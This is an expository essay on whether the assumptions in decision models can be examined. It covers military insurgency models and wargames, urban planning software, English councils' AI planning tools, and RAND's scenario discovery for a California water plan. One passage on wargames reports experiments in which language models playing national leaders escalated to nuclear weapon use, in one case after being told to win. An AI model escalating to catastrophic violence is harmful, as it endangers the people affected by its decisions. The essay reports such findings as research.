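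The warning about a single equation is too strong. If each of 1,000 equations had a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be about 37%, so hardly any large model would be usable by this standard. In practice, many errors barely change the result, while a few reverse it. Analysts can look for the assumptions that matter most by varying each one and watching the output, but they need evidence about the real country to tell whether those assumptions are right.

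Lukens proposes a much smaller model with four parts: friendly forces, enemy forces, the host country's forces and the population. In one demonstration, the insurgents win because the host country's forces fail. In another, they lose because the population stops supporting them and the host country's forces grow. An official could read all the equations in a few minutes, which is an advantage. But the demonstrations show only that the model can produce either ending. Lukens leaves other analysts to estimate the relationships from data on the war in Iraq.

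Leaving something out of a model is also an assumption. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare* describes a wargame about an invasion in the Indo-Pacific whose organisers removed all civilians to concentrate on tank battles. A small model of an insurgency that omits the economy is less extreme, but it could also leave out the factor that decides the war.

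The planners in the October 2007 experiment had already noticed part of the problem. They rated COMPOEX's models significantly below neutral for strategic planning, and the experts observing them also gave low ratings. The ratings show that experienced users thought the models were better suited to planning a campaign than to answering larger questions. They don't prove that the Africa Study was bound to fail, because Africa needed new versions of the models.

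### Replacing the equations with experts

The Marine Corps led the Joint Irregular Warfare Analytic Baseline, a replacement for the Africa Study. Its team chose not to use conventional computer simulation. It treated social and cultural questions as central from the start, brought in the State Department, other agencies and academics, and tried several social science methods. More usually, a modeller organises the analysis around military tasks and asks experts at the end to estimate a few numbers for the "soft" factors. An anthropologist who joins at that stage can object to a number, but she is too late to challenge the question the model was built to answer.

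Modellers have a reasonable reply. *Implementing Irregular Warfare Policy Using Modeling and Simulation*, a paper on counterinsurgency, argues that simulation can combine the knowledge of several experts, trace complicated consequences from different starting points, and give useful results when a lot of data is missing. The first two points are persuasive. Five experts can't keep track of how a change in police pay affects smuggling, then customs revenue, then police pay again. The point about missing data is weaker, because modellers fill the gaps with guesses, and the output looks the same whether a number came from a survey or a guess.

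Replacing the simulation with experts made the reasoning easier to discuss but harder to test. Experts have hidden assumptions too. One who predicts that a tribe will support the government may be relying on memories of a different tribe 20 years ago. Colleagues can ask her to explain her prediction, which they can't do with an equation, but she may not know why she made it. They also can't rerun her judgement with one belief changed and everything else the same, as planners could with the two models of Afghanistan.

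RAND (2014), a review of analysts' support for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, provides some outside evidence on where modelling works. It concluded that analysts had often helped with tactics, logistics and protecting troops, but found little evidence of success in assessing whole campaigns or deciding what forces to have. It said that spending more on models for those two purposes, without rethinking the theory behind them, would be "putting good money after bad". The successes came mostly in areas where analysts can soon find out whether they were right, for example by checking whether a convoy arrived, whereas a decision about the size of the army might take ten years to prove wrong.

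### Who decides whether the carrier sinks

A similar dispute has continued over conventional wargames, in which people play opposing sides and umpires decide what happens when they fight. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work at the US Naval War College, object to handing the umpires' job to computers. They argue that when an umpire rules that missiles have sunk an aircraft carrier, players can ask for the reasons and dispute them. People often accept the same ruling from a model without question, although it may depend on guesses about the enemy hidden in its code. They also warn that players may try to beat the software instead of learning how to fight an opponent.

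Modellers worry about how much confidence people place in models, but some of them encourage it. Philip Costello, an engineer at NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, supplied models for a large wargame. NAVSEA quotes him as saying that modelling gives commanders more confidence in a result than "a group of subject matter experts debating", and that it tells them what will most likely happen. His models may well be better than the debate, but the extra confidence is justified only if someone has compared their results with real engagements. Few naval battles are available for that comparison.

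Floros (2025), in *Wired for War (#Not)*, defends computer wargames by noting that umpires also decide by criteria they don't state. Floros, a retired Greek admiral who advises a wargame software company, recalls the games Japan held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. American aircraft sank a Japanese carrier in the game, but a high-ranking umpire declared that it had survived. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. Floros argues that software works from documented values, regardless of whose flagship is involved. It can also replay a battle many times, which shows whether a result was typical or a fluke.

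The Midway story is good evidence against the idea that human umpires are open to challenge. Everyone in the room could see the ruling, but a junior officer would have needed courage to dispute it. The players did at least know that somebody had overruled the result, whereas they might never have noticed if a programmer had made carriers too hard to sink.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Floros accepts that manual games suit vague, strategic problems better. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar support using models to calculate the odds of common engagements in advance, and to work out which sensors can detect which ships, because that is largely physics. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, which Compton and Mroszczyk later wrote with Sampson, reports that simulation was central to the umpires' work in Global 21, the college's largest game, with over 700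 participants. It helped the umpires decide how forces found and tracked some of the ships, and they could respond to changes while it ran. But it required more computing equipment, specialists and space, and it fitted badly with a game played in turns because it created demand for almost continuous rulings.

Language models can now replace the players as well. In experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide evidence about language models rather than about people. They suspect that the models escalate because their training text is full of threats and deterrence.

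War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small experiment suggesting another cause. Two AI-played countries with a border dispute avoided war when they set their own aims, and did so again after the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. The organisers ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in other ways, so they don't claim to have found the cause. But an instruction to win is an assumption that anyone can read and change, and the organisers learned that it might matter by changing it.

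## City planners' objections to urban models

American city planners lost faith in large models of society more than 30 years before the Africa Study failed. In the 1960s, researchers built computer models of whole metropolitan areas, often with public money, to forecast where people would live, work and travel. Planning departments hardly used them. In 1973, the planning researcher Douglass Lee published *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, which concluded that the models had achieved none of their builders' goals. Lee said they failed because they needed too much data and were too complex for their intended users to understand. Most of the funding for new models then stopped. Planners have made much the same complaints about later tools.

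### Lee's seven charges

Lee accused the models of seven sins. Two of them, wrongheadedness and complicatedness, concern what the models hid from their users.

| Charge | The fault | Would showing the assumptions cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | One model tries to copy a whole city and serve many purposes at once | No |
| Grossness | The results are too coarse for the decisions planners face | No |
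| Hungriness | The model needs more data than a city can collect | No |
| Wrongheadedness | The equations don't do what the modellers believe they do | Often, if somebody checks them |
| Complicatedness | The parts interact in too many ways for anyone to follow | Only a little |
| Mechanicalness | The computer's way of calculating distorts the results | No |
| Expensiveness | The model costs more than its answers are worth | No |

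Suppose a model's builders believe it places new households in districts near jobs, but a programmer has capped every district's growth at 3% a year to stop the model from putting half the region's growth in one place. If most districts reach the cap, it determines where households go, and distance to jobs hardly matters. Planners can object to the cap if they can see it, but if they are shown only the finished map, they will think it reflects where the jobs are.

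Making a model's assumptions open to review does not solve the shortage of data, and more detailed results require more data. A model that divides a region into 100 zones needs travel times for 10,000 pairs of zones, including trips within a zone. A planner deciding about a single neighbourhood needs smaller zones, but cutting each zone into four makes 400 zones and 160,000 pairs.

Lee also recommended that modellers make their assumptions transparent, start from a policy problem, rely less on theory and objectivity, and give up needlessly complex tools. Modellers tend to overlook these recommendations, according to te Brömmelstroet's *Making planning support systems matter* (2010). When Lee returned to the subject in 1994, computers had improved enormously, but he thought modellers' attitudes had barely changed. He argued that planners would rather have several rough, overlapping estimates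 than one detailed model. If the estimates differ, a planner can see that the answer is uncertain.

### Why Dutch planners left the tools unused

*Equip the warrior instead of manning the equipment* (te Brömmelstroet, 2010) reports a March 2007 web survey of Dutch practitioners about software for planning land use and transport together. Of the 124 respondents, 62 worked in land-use planning, 60 worked in transport and two didn't give their field. More than three-quarters used such tools, and 31 developed them. The respondents rated 12 possible obstacles that te Brömmelstroet took from earlier research.

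Almost two-thirds of the respondents, and three-quarters of those in transport, rated lack of transparency as a big or very big problem. Land-use planners were about as bothered that the results meant little to planners, residents and politicians as they were by the lack of transparency. The other leading complaints were that the tools were hard to use and didn't let planners experiment. Price, calculation time and being too comprehensive ranked low, though the last had been one of Lee's main criticisms. Even the lowest-ranked obstacle was a problem for nearly 22% of respondents.

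Developers thought the four leading obstacles were far less serious than planners did. The obstacle developers chose most often, at 52%, was that planners didn't know the tools existed. Publicity would help if the developers are right, but if the planners are right, it would mostly introduce more people to tools they can't follow.

Respondents also agreed that the tools fitted the planning process poorly and were too far removed from the political process. Only 12% reported that anyone used the tools during workshops, because consultants mostly ran them in the back office. One respondent complained that people used the tools in "fact-fighting battles" instead of establishing the facts together. Transparency might not stop this and could even make it worse, because an opponent of a housing scheme can search a published list of assumptions for the weakest one.

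The 95 respondents with experience of joint land-use and transport projects named conflicting interests as the main barrier to success, followed by the lack of a common language. Three-quarters of respondents said that the tools' output had given people new insights, but only 26% said that it had created a common language. A tool that states its assumptions clearly could plausibly help create one, but it can't do much about conflicting interests, such as when a transport department wants a road where the housing department wants homes.

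The survey is good evidence of what practitioners disliked but weaker evidence of why they left the tools unused, because they chose their answers from a list that already included transparency, and nobody compared how often they used open and opaque tools.

Other Dutch research found obstacles outside the software. Vonk, Geertman and Schot studied the strengths and weaknesses of planning tools, partly through online surveys of experts and interviews with 43 employees of regional planning organisations. Developers offered advanced systems, while planners wanted simpler ones. Managers also thought introducing the tools was risky, technical specialists and planners cooperated poorly, and many planners had never tried one. There was very little proof that the tools improved planning, so the managers' caution seems reasonable.

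### Setting the growth assumptions in "What if?"

The American planning professor Richard Klosterman designed "What if?", a program that is close to what Lee had asked for. It calculates what would happen if the user's assumptions were right, rather than trying to predict a town's future. The user decides what makes land suitable for building, how much growth to expect, and which policies should limit where the growth goes. The program then works out how much land the growth needs and assigns the growth to the most suitable sites.

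Suppose a town expects 11,400 more residents over 20 years. The planner assumes that an average household has 2.4 people, that 5% of homes stand empty at any time, that a fifth of the new homes will fit on land already built up, and that builders put 20 homes on each hectare of new land. The calculation is:

land needed = new residents ÷ household size ÷ (1 − share of homes empty) × (1 − share on built-up land) ÷ homes per hectare

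With her figures, 4,750 new households need 5,000 homes, of which 4,000 go on new land and take up 200 hectares. She can then change the two assumptions she is least sure of.

| | Starting assumptions | Smaller households | Denser building | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per household | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Homes per hectare | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| New homes needed | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
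| Homes on new land | 4,000 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| New land, in hectares | 200 | 240 | 160 | 192 |

If households shrink, the town needs another 40 hectares, but slightly denser building would save more land than that. The council can influence density through its planning rules but can't control how many people share a home, so the planner now knows to present density to the councillors.

The choice of sites depends on values as well as facts. Suppose a planner rates two fields from 1 to 5 on flatness and closeness to a sewer. The north field gets 5 and 1, and the south field gets 2 and 5. If flatness counts double, the north field wins by 11 points to 9. If closeness to a sewer counts double, the south field wins by 12 to 7. Neither weighting is a mistake. A resident who would rather keep the south field can see that the result depends on somebody's choice of weighting, and can argue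 for a different one.

### What a simple model leaves out

Modellers can fairly reply that a simple model may leave out the effect that matters most. For example, a bypass built to serve the new homes might also shorten the drive to a nearby city. If some of the city's workers then moved to the town and raised its growth by a fifth, to 13,680 people, they would need 240 hectares at the original household size and density, as many as if households had shrunk. The planner could enter 13,680 herself, but "What if?" takes growth as given and doesn't show that the road might change it, so she would have to think of that herself.

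Larger models include such loops. UrbanSim, for example, simulates how households, businesses and developers choose locations, and planners can link it to a traffic model so that a new road changes where people want to live. A town deciding whether to build the bypass needs some estimate of this effect, because leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

But a model can include an effect and still represent it wrongly. *Inverting normative city theories and computational urban models* (2017) reports a paradox described by the urban modeller Michael Batty, in which adding more detail about how people make decisions makes a model harder to validate and less likely to reproduce the real city.

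The Dutch respondents' answers depended on the stage of planning, which suggests a partial solution. They thought existing tools were adequate for evaluating strategies but poor at helping people come up with them. Planners could use a simple tool while deciding whether the city should grow north or south, then commission a detailed model once they have two or three serious options. By then, however, they may have ruled out the best option because the simple tool left out an effect. Asking a traffic modeller at the start which effects are missing would take very little effort.

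### A part in building the model

Some researchers think that letting planners see inside a finished model is the wrong remedy. In a chapter on the subject, te Brömmelstroet and Schrijnen quote the modeller Vennix and colleagues, who found that people learn most while building a model rather than afterward. They recommend that developers and planners work together on a real planning problem, testing the tool and revising it in short cycles. Army officers struggled to read plans that CADET had made for them, and city planners may have similar trouble with a finished model, even a fully documented one.

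Their argument rests on a difference between modellers' knowledge, which is mostly explicit, in the form of equations and data, and planners' knowledge, much of which is tacit, learned from experience and hard to write down. A planner may know that nobody in the eastern suburbs uses the station, because the footpath floods, but she might not think to mention it until she sees a map that shows residents walking there. The modeller can change the model if she sees the map while he is still working on it, but if she first sees it a year later, all she can do is distrust the result.

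The chapter also suggests why decades of calls for transparency have achieved so little. It cites Meadows and Robinson, who concluded that modellers know they should keep models simple and clear but earn publications and status from technical sophistication. Modellers who had to meet with planners every few weeks would at least find out when the planners could no longer follow the model.

The planning scholar Robert Goodspeed argues, on more political grounds, that experts and the people affected by a plan should jointly choose a model's goals and scope, how it represents the city, and what counts as good evidence. Disclosure usually comes after those choices, so a resident can read every assumption in a model of car traffic and still have no way to ask why it leaves out pedestrians. Goodspeed would still keep a division of labour between professionals and the public.

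Building a model together helps those who take part, but a planner who joins the department two years later, or a resident who opposes the plan, still needs the assumptions in writing. People may also trust a model more because they helped to make it, whether or not it is any good, and a group that shares a mistaken belief will probably build it into the model. Amsterdam's transport department tried the approach when it wanted to use its traffic model for planning land use as well. Te Brömmelstroet and Schrijnen use that case to illustrate their method and suggest hypotheses, and don't claim it proves that the resulting plans were better.

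### An experiment with 133 students

In *Tables, Tablets and Flexibility*, Champlin, te Brömmelstroet and Pelzer (2018) tested how much freedom people should have in a planning session. They randomly assigned 133 planning undergraduates to 23 groups and gave each group 40 minutes to propose ways to reduce the harm a busy road was doing to a development site in Utrecht. Every group used Urban Strategy, software that can estimate the effects of a change to the city within about a minute. A trained operator ran the software, and a facilitator kept the session on schedule.

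The groups with the least freedom received maps of noise and air pollution and a fixed timetable of ten minutes each for brainstorming, calculation and refinement. Other groups could choose their two indicators. The groups with the most freedom chose their indicators and designed their own timetable. Experts who didn't know which group was which rated each group's three best ideas on a five-point scale, and the students rated the session on a seven-point scale.

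| | Least freedom | Choice of indicators | Choice of indicators and timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.6 |
| Effectiveness of the best ideas (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.79 | 3.19 |
| "The result offers a real solution" (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| "The other participants understand my view" (1–7) | 5.42 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| "The instrument was transparent" (1–7) | 5.49 | 5.62 | 5.43 |

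The differences in the number and quality of ideas were small enough to be due to chance, but students with the least freedom were significantly more likely to think that they had found a real solution and that others understood them. Champlin and colleagues suggest that limiting the choices let students concentrate on the problem instead of the tool.

Even this result is shaky. The students rated 34 statements, and the researchers compared the ratings by amount of freedom and again by whether the group had used tablets or a large touch-screen table. Five of these 68 comparisons were significant, but three or four would look significant by chance alone. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether 98 of the students used tablets or a table, which weakens the comparison between the two.

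The experiment suggests that offering people more choices in a short session may not help them, and could leave them less satisfied. It doesn't refute the case for building models together, since no group built or edited a model. Picking two maps from a menu is a much smaller role than telling a modeller about the flooded footpath.

The students who found the tool transparent were only slightly more likely to trust the outcome (a correlation of .22). Trust correlated more strongly with thinking that the session was well organised (.33) and that the output communicated well (.41). The students gave all these opinions at the end of one session, so the correlations can't show what caused the trust or whether the outcome deserved it.

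### AI tools in planning departments

Newer software hasn't closed the gap between developers and planners. Jiang, Geertman and Witte (2022), in *Planning First, Tools Second*, report that many digital tools from private companies develop faster than planners can adapt, and that planners seldom help small academic teams create their tools. In England, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) has involved planners more closely in a set of AI tools that councils began to test in 2025 and 2026.

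Extract has the best published evidence. It turns scans of old planning documents into digital records, which includes finding the right place on a modern map and tracing the boundaries. i.AI, the government team that developed it with the ministry, tested it on 413 documents that already had digital records. *Extract evaluation* gives these estimates of how often its maps would need only minor edits:

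| Document | What it does | Good drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation Area | Protects the character of a historic area | 81–89% |
| Article 4 Direction | Removes the right to make certain changes without planning permission | 40–58% |
| Tree Preservation Order | Protects particular trees or woodlands | 58–72% |

Extract produces a draft in about two minutes, while making a record by hand takes between 15 minutes and two hours. Allowing for corrections, i.AI expects councils to save 40–55% of the total time. i.AI says Extract is unsuitable for use without human review. Extract can also give different answers for the same document. When the team ran the full test three times, it got at least one good draft for only three-quarters of the documents.

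Extract makes review fairly easy. Officers can open the original document in a separate window and correct each part of the draft. Because the software locates the map and traces the shapes separately, an officer who finds the map in the wrong place may still be able to use the shapes. MHCLG's *Extract* (2026) credits much of the progress to developers who worked alongside planning officers, as te Brömmelstroet had recommended.

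The evaluation measured the drafts, though, not how many mistakes officers caught. This matters because other planning software will use the finished records. A tree in a draft counts as roughly in the right place if it is within 10 metres of its true position, which could put it in the neighbour's garden. If an officer misses the error, software that uses the record will treat the neighbour's garden as protected. By June 2026, 50 authorities were using Extract, mostly on Tree Preservation Orders, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026).

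Another tool groups and summarises the public's comments on local plans. MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes how the ministry paid for tests with five more authorities after a promising pilot in Greater Cambridge. The categories in such a tool are assumptions too. If it files a complaint about the bus to the hospital under "transport", the officer responsible for health services may never read it.

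A more ambitious prototype helps officers decide on applications for work such as extensions and conservatories. Planners helped choose it from working prototypes built by bidders, and officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing it in May 2026. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes the tool's role as administrative, with officers still weighing competing considerations. But in Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*, a Barnet executive said it can also "undertake a provisional assessment" and draft the foundations of a report, which is closer to judgement. An officer who starts from a draft recommending approval may check the reasons it gives without looking for what it left out, such as the neighbour's only kitchen window.

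The ministry says it is working with experts to make sure the tool handles policies and precedents transparently, but doesn't describe what officers can see or change. IDM's *Blacktown Council deploys AI assistant for Development Applications* reports that New South Wales, Australia, has funded AI planning tools in 16 councils and requires councils to be able to explain how their algorithms work. A general explanation of how a language model works would do little to help an officer understand why it recommended approving a particular extension. A list of the policies it applied and the measurements it took from the drawings, with a way to correct them, would be more useful.

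In October 2026, Google DeepMind, which helped to build the prototype, announced results for PlanAssist, apparently the same tool under a new name. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that the tool reduced the time needed to assess householder applications by up to 58%. This figure comes from the developer, describes the best result rather than the typical one, and measures only speed. The councils could learn more by having officers assess some applications without the tool and comparing their decisions with those made using it, especially in cases where the tool's provisional assessment was wrong.

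## Water managers shown the conditions under which their plan fails

A planner using "What if?" has to decide which assumptions to change. That is manageable with four assumptions, but a long-range water plan depends on dozens, and the worst results may occur when several are wrong at once. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, uses a computer to search for the combinations that cause trouble. Analysts test a plan under hundreds of combinations of assumptions, then look for the few conditions that best distinguish the cases in which it fails. RAND tried the method on the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served 800,000 people in southern California, and asked managers and officials how clear and useful they found it.

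Robust decision making has roots in an argument within RAND about combat simulations. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces were on their way. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. The method is one answer to the sceptics, because analysts can use it to find out which assumptions a decision depends on even if nobody knows which assumptions are right.

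### A water plan for the old climate

The agency expected to serve another 300,000 people by 2025. In 2005 it got slightly more than half its water from the ground, a third from imports and about 1% from recycled wastewater. According to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), the agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water. Managers were confident the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but they hadn't yet considered what would happen if it changed.

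Climate scientists combined the projections of 21 global models. They expected summers in the region to be between 0.1 and 2°C warmer by 2030. Winter rain and snow might increase by roughly 10%, but was more likely to decrease, by as much as 20%. The scientists then created hundreds of possible weather records by reshuffling the region's past weather to fit these trends. In doing so, they assumed that weather would vary from day to day and month to month as it had in the past.

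### Running one plan through 200 futures

The analysis went through these steps:

1. Fix the plan. The analysts took the agency's plan as written and assumed that it would follow it unchanged until 2040.
2. Choose the uncertain assumptions and a range for each. They included the climate, how much rain soaks down into the groundwater, how far climate change cuts imports, how much water new housing uses, and whether the agency meets its own recycling targets on time. The agency's planners and people from the community helped to estimate how likely it was to meet its targets.
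3. Run the plan through many combinations of these assumptions. Each combination is one "future", and the analysts used 200, spread across the ranges.
4. Set a threshold for failure. A future counted as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion in total, about 20% more than the agency could expect to pay if all its planning assumptions held.
5. Search for the conditions that best separate the failures from the rest. RAND calls this step "scenario discovery".
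6. Change the plan to deal with those conditions and run it through the same futures again.

The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. In one mild future, it cost $3.3 billion and there were no shortages. In a bad one, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and shortages added another $1.9 billion.

Dewar's Assumption-Based Planning is also a way to find the assumptions that could make a plan fail, but it relies on people to judge how much each one matters. Here a simulation does much of that assessment and can find combinations of assumptions that nobody would think to discuss, although people still have to choose what goes into step 2.

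### Coverage and density

A manager can do little with a list of 120 futures in which the plan fails, so the search has to replace the list with a short rule. Analysts judge the rule by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that it picks out, and its density, which is the share of the futures it picks out that are failures.

Suppose a different plan fails in 120 of 500 futures. The analysts try the rule "rainfall drops by more than 10% and imports drop by more than 15%". The rule matches 100 futures, and the plan fails in 80 of them.

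coverage = 80 ÷ 120 = 67%

density = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

The rule misses 40 failures and includes 20 futures in which the plan succeeds. The analysts could loosen it by dropping the condition on imports, or tighten it by adding one on groundwater.

| Rule | Futures picked out | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall drops by more than 10% | 220 | 110 | 92% | 50% |
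| The same, and imports drop by more than 15% | 100 | 80 | 67% | 80% |
| The same, and less rain reaches the groundwater | 50 | 48 | 40% | 96% |

A manager choosing what to monitor might prefer the loosest rule, because it misses only ten failures. If she has to persuade a board to pay for a reservoir, she might prefer the strictest rule, because the plan fails almost every time that rule's conditions are met.

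Analysts often use an algorithm called PRIM, which works through this trade-off gradually. It starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one end of an assumption's range, each time choosing the slice whose removal raises density most. Each trim usually removes some failures too, so coverage falls as density rises, and the analyst decides where to stop. The analyst also has to keep the rule simple enough to explain, an aim that the course slides *Scenario discovery* call "highly subjective".

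A density of 80% means that the plan failed in 80% of the futures the analysts ran under those conditions. Readers can easily mistake this for an 80% chance of failure, but it would be one only if those futures were all equally likely, which nobody has established.

### Three conditions and a cheaper plan

At Inland Empire, the search found three conditions: a large drop in rain and snow, a large effect of climate change on imports, and less rain soaking into the groundwater. RAND reports that all three had to hold at once for high costs to be likely. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, a set of slides by one of the method's developers, reports that the three conditions explained 70% of the expensive futures. A manager who watched only for these conditions would be unprepared for the other 30%, which were expensive without all three.

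The analysts next compared nine plans, including the original. Some added measures immediately, such as faster recycling or capturing more storm water, and never changed after that. Others had a signpost, meaning that the agency would invest in efficiency and storm-water capture if its average reserve over five years fell below a set level. Adding only this signpost to the original plan cut failures from about 120 to 30. *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (Lempert and Groves, 2010) reported a similar figure, with 72% of the high-cost outcomes removed. It also found that the agency could remove more than 80% by also expanding a groundwater storage programme and speeding up recycling at the start.

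These gains depend on the agency checking the reserve every few years and on a future board then paying for the extra measures. The simulated agency always does both. A real agency might be short of money in a drought, or might argue that the low reserve was only a run of bad luck.

According to Lempert, the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency immediately and to monitor the rest. RAND adds that the agency also used the results to promote its existing plan to partners and to justify going further. This is better evidence of influence than most planning tools have, but the decision wasn't very hard. The agency expected many local measures to cost less than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce risk. It still had to weigh the staff time and political goodwill that early action would use up, neither of which was in the model.

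### What the managers and officials said

RAND presented its results in four workshops to the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) described the workshops in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, partly to provide a basis for refining the approach. The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and robust decision making, with surveys during the sessions.

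The analysts built the traditional scenarios around two questions they considered important: whether the climate would become hotter and drier or slightly warmer and wetter, and whether the agency would meet its targets. Of the four resulting scenarios, the two wetter ones gave the agency no trouble. In the drier ones, it ran short in 19% of years if it met its targets and 42% if it missed them. The lesson was that the agency should meet its targets.

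The search through 200 futures gave a more surprising answer, since none of its three conditions concerned the targets. A manager who had seen only the four scenarios might not have thought to ask about water soaking into the ground. Lempert summarises how participants rated the two approaches:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| It provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
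| It provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| It is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The criticism in the last row is serious because a water manager usually has to convince an elected board. She needs only one sentence to describe a dry future in which the agency misses its targets. For the other result, she has to explain why anyone would simulate 200 futures, what counts as failure, and why three things have to go wrong together. Lempert accepts that the method needs more work before policy-makers can easily understand it. He also reports that the traditional scenarios gave the agency much of the information it needed, so a smaller agency might reasonably settle for them.

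The fourth workshop tested different ways of displaying the results. Participants preferred a scatter plot, with one dot for each future, to a bar chart of costs. Afterwards, 35% said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, and 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, but 75% thought its planners were better able to cope.

Participants saw the plan fail 120 times, but they also saw changes that prevented most of the failures, which may explain that last figure. Lempert concludes that analysts should present ways to respond alongside the uncertainty. This is sensible, because people who hear only bad news may stop listening. But the survey can't show whether the extra confidence was justified, since participants would probably have felt just as reassured if the analysts had left out a serious threat.

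The rise in perceived likelihood is more worrying. The futures showed what would happen under various conditions, not how often those conditions would occur. Some participants may have had a good reason to change their minds, because the climate projections taught them that a drier future was more likely than they had thought. Others may have changed their minds only because they saw many dots above the threshold.

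### Scenarios against forecasts

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of scenarios from everything else that happens in a workshop. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies, but the tool described the future to some people as scenarios and to others as a forecast. The two groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform reasonably well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

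Whether they chose better depends on how likely the worst cases are and how much harm they do. For example, suppose one strategy yields 100 tonnes of fish a year in nine futures out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while another yields 70 tonnes in all of them. If the ten futures are equally likely, the first averages 90 tonnes and the second 70. A village with no other income may be right to give up 20 tonnes on average to avoid a year without fish, but a large company with ten fisheries in different seas probably isn't. The scenarios draw attention to the tenth future, but they don't show which of these positions the planner is in.

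The fishery experiment also does not show whether people can use the rules that scenario discovery produces. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied this through behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. They used scenarios from algorithms that find clusters of failures, and from principal component analysis, which merges several assumptions into one. Merging can fit the failures more closely, but a rule such as "twice the drop in rainfall plus the drop in imports exceeds 35%" is harder for a board to picture than a separate limit on each.

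Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023) covers a later talk in which Parker said that concrete scenarios can draw attention to rare but disastrous outcomes that decision-makers would otherwise neglect, but can also make those outcomes seem likelier than they are. The increase in perceived likelihood at Inland Empire could be an example of either effect. Parker suggested presenting scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions, which may also feel less threatening to people who would rather not think about them.

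### Who chose the ranges?

Critics can object that this method only moves the judgement to a less visible place. A forecaster has to defend a single number, but an analyst who runs 200 futures may seem to have considered everything, even though the failures she finds depend on the ranges and threshold she chose.

The Inland Empire results partly support this objection. Rain and snow decreased in all 200 futures, so the plan failed in 60% of the drier futures tested, which is very different from a 60% chance of failure. RAND's summary mentions this restriction in a parenthesis, while Lempert's slides give the same 120 out of 200 without mentioning it. If the analysts had added 200 wetter futures and the plan had succeeded in all of them, it would have failed in 30% of the total, with no change in the plan or the climate.

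The cost threshold that defines failure matters just as much. In the invented example with 500 futures, suppose the analysts raise that threshold so that only 60 futures fail instead of 120. The rule about rainfall and imports still picks out the same 100 futures, but only 55 of them now fail. Its coverage rises from 67% to 92%, but its density falls from 80% to 55%, so it is now only a rough warning of failure.

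Defenders of the method can reply that every forecast also depends on such choices, and that here anyone can change them and repeat the analysis. At Inland Empire, for example, the analysts assumed that the agency would cover a shortage by buying extra imports at about 2.5 times the current price. In the bad future described earlier, shortages cost $1.9 billion. At the current price they would have cost $0.76 billion, and the total would have been $4.16 billion, still above the threshold. An official who thought the assumed price was too high could therefore see that the plan would fail in that future even at the current price. In a future where supply cost $3.3 billion and shortages $1 billion, however, using the current price would lower the total from $4.3 billion to $3.7 billion, and the plan would no longer fail.

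People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on the probabilities. Suppose a storm-water scheme costs $100 million and prevents a $400 million loss if the three conditions occur. On average, it pays for itself if the probability of that happening is above 25%. A manager who thinks the probability is 30% and a scientist who thinks it is 60% can both support the scheme. If the manager thinks it is 10%, they at least know that the probability is what they need to resolve.

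This reply is convincing only if someone other than the analysts can repeat the runs, or at least knows which runs to ask for. Lempert's slides describe analysts presenting results, and a board member who never learned that the wetter futures were missing had no reason to request them. Widening the ranges also wouldn't account for anything the model leaves out, such as an earthquake that cut the canal carrying imported water.

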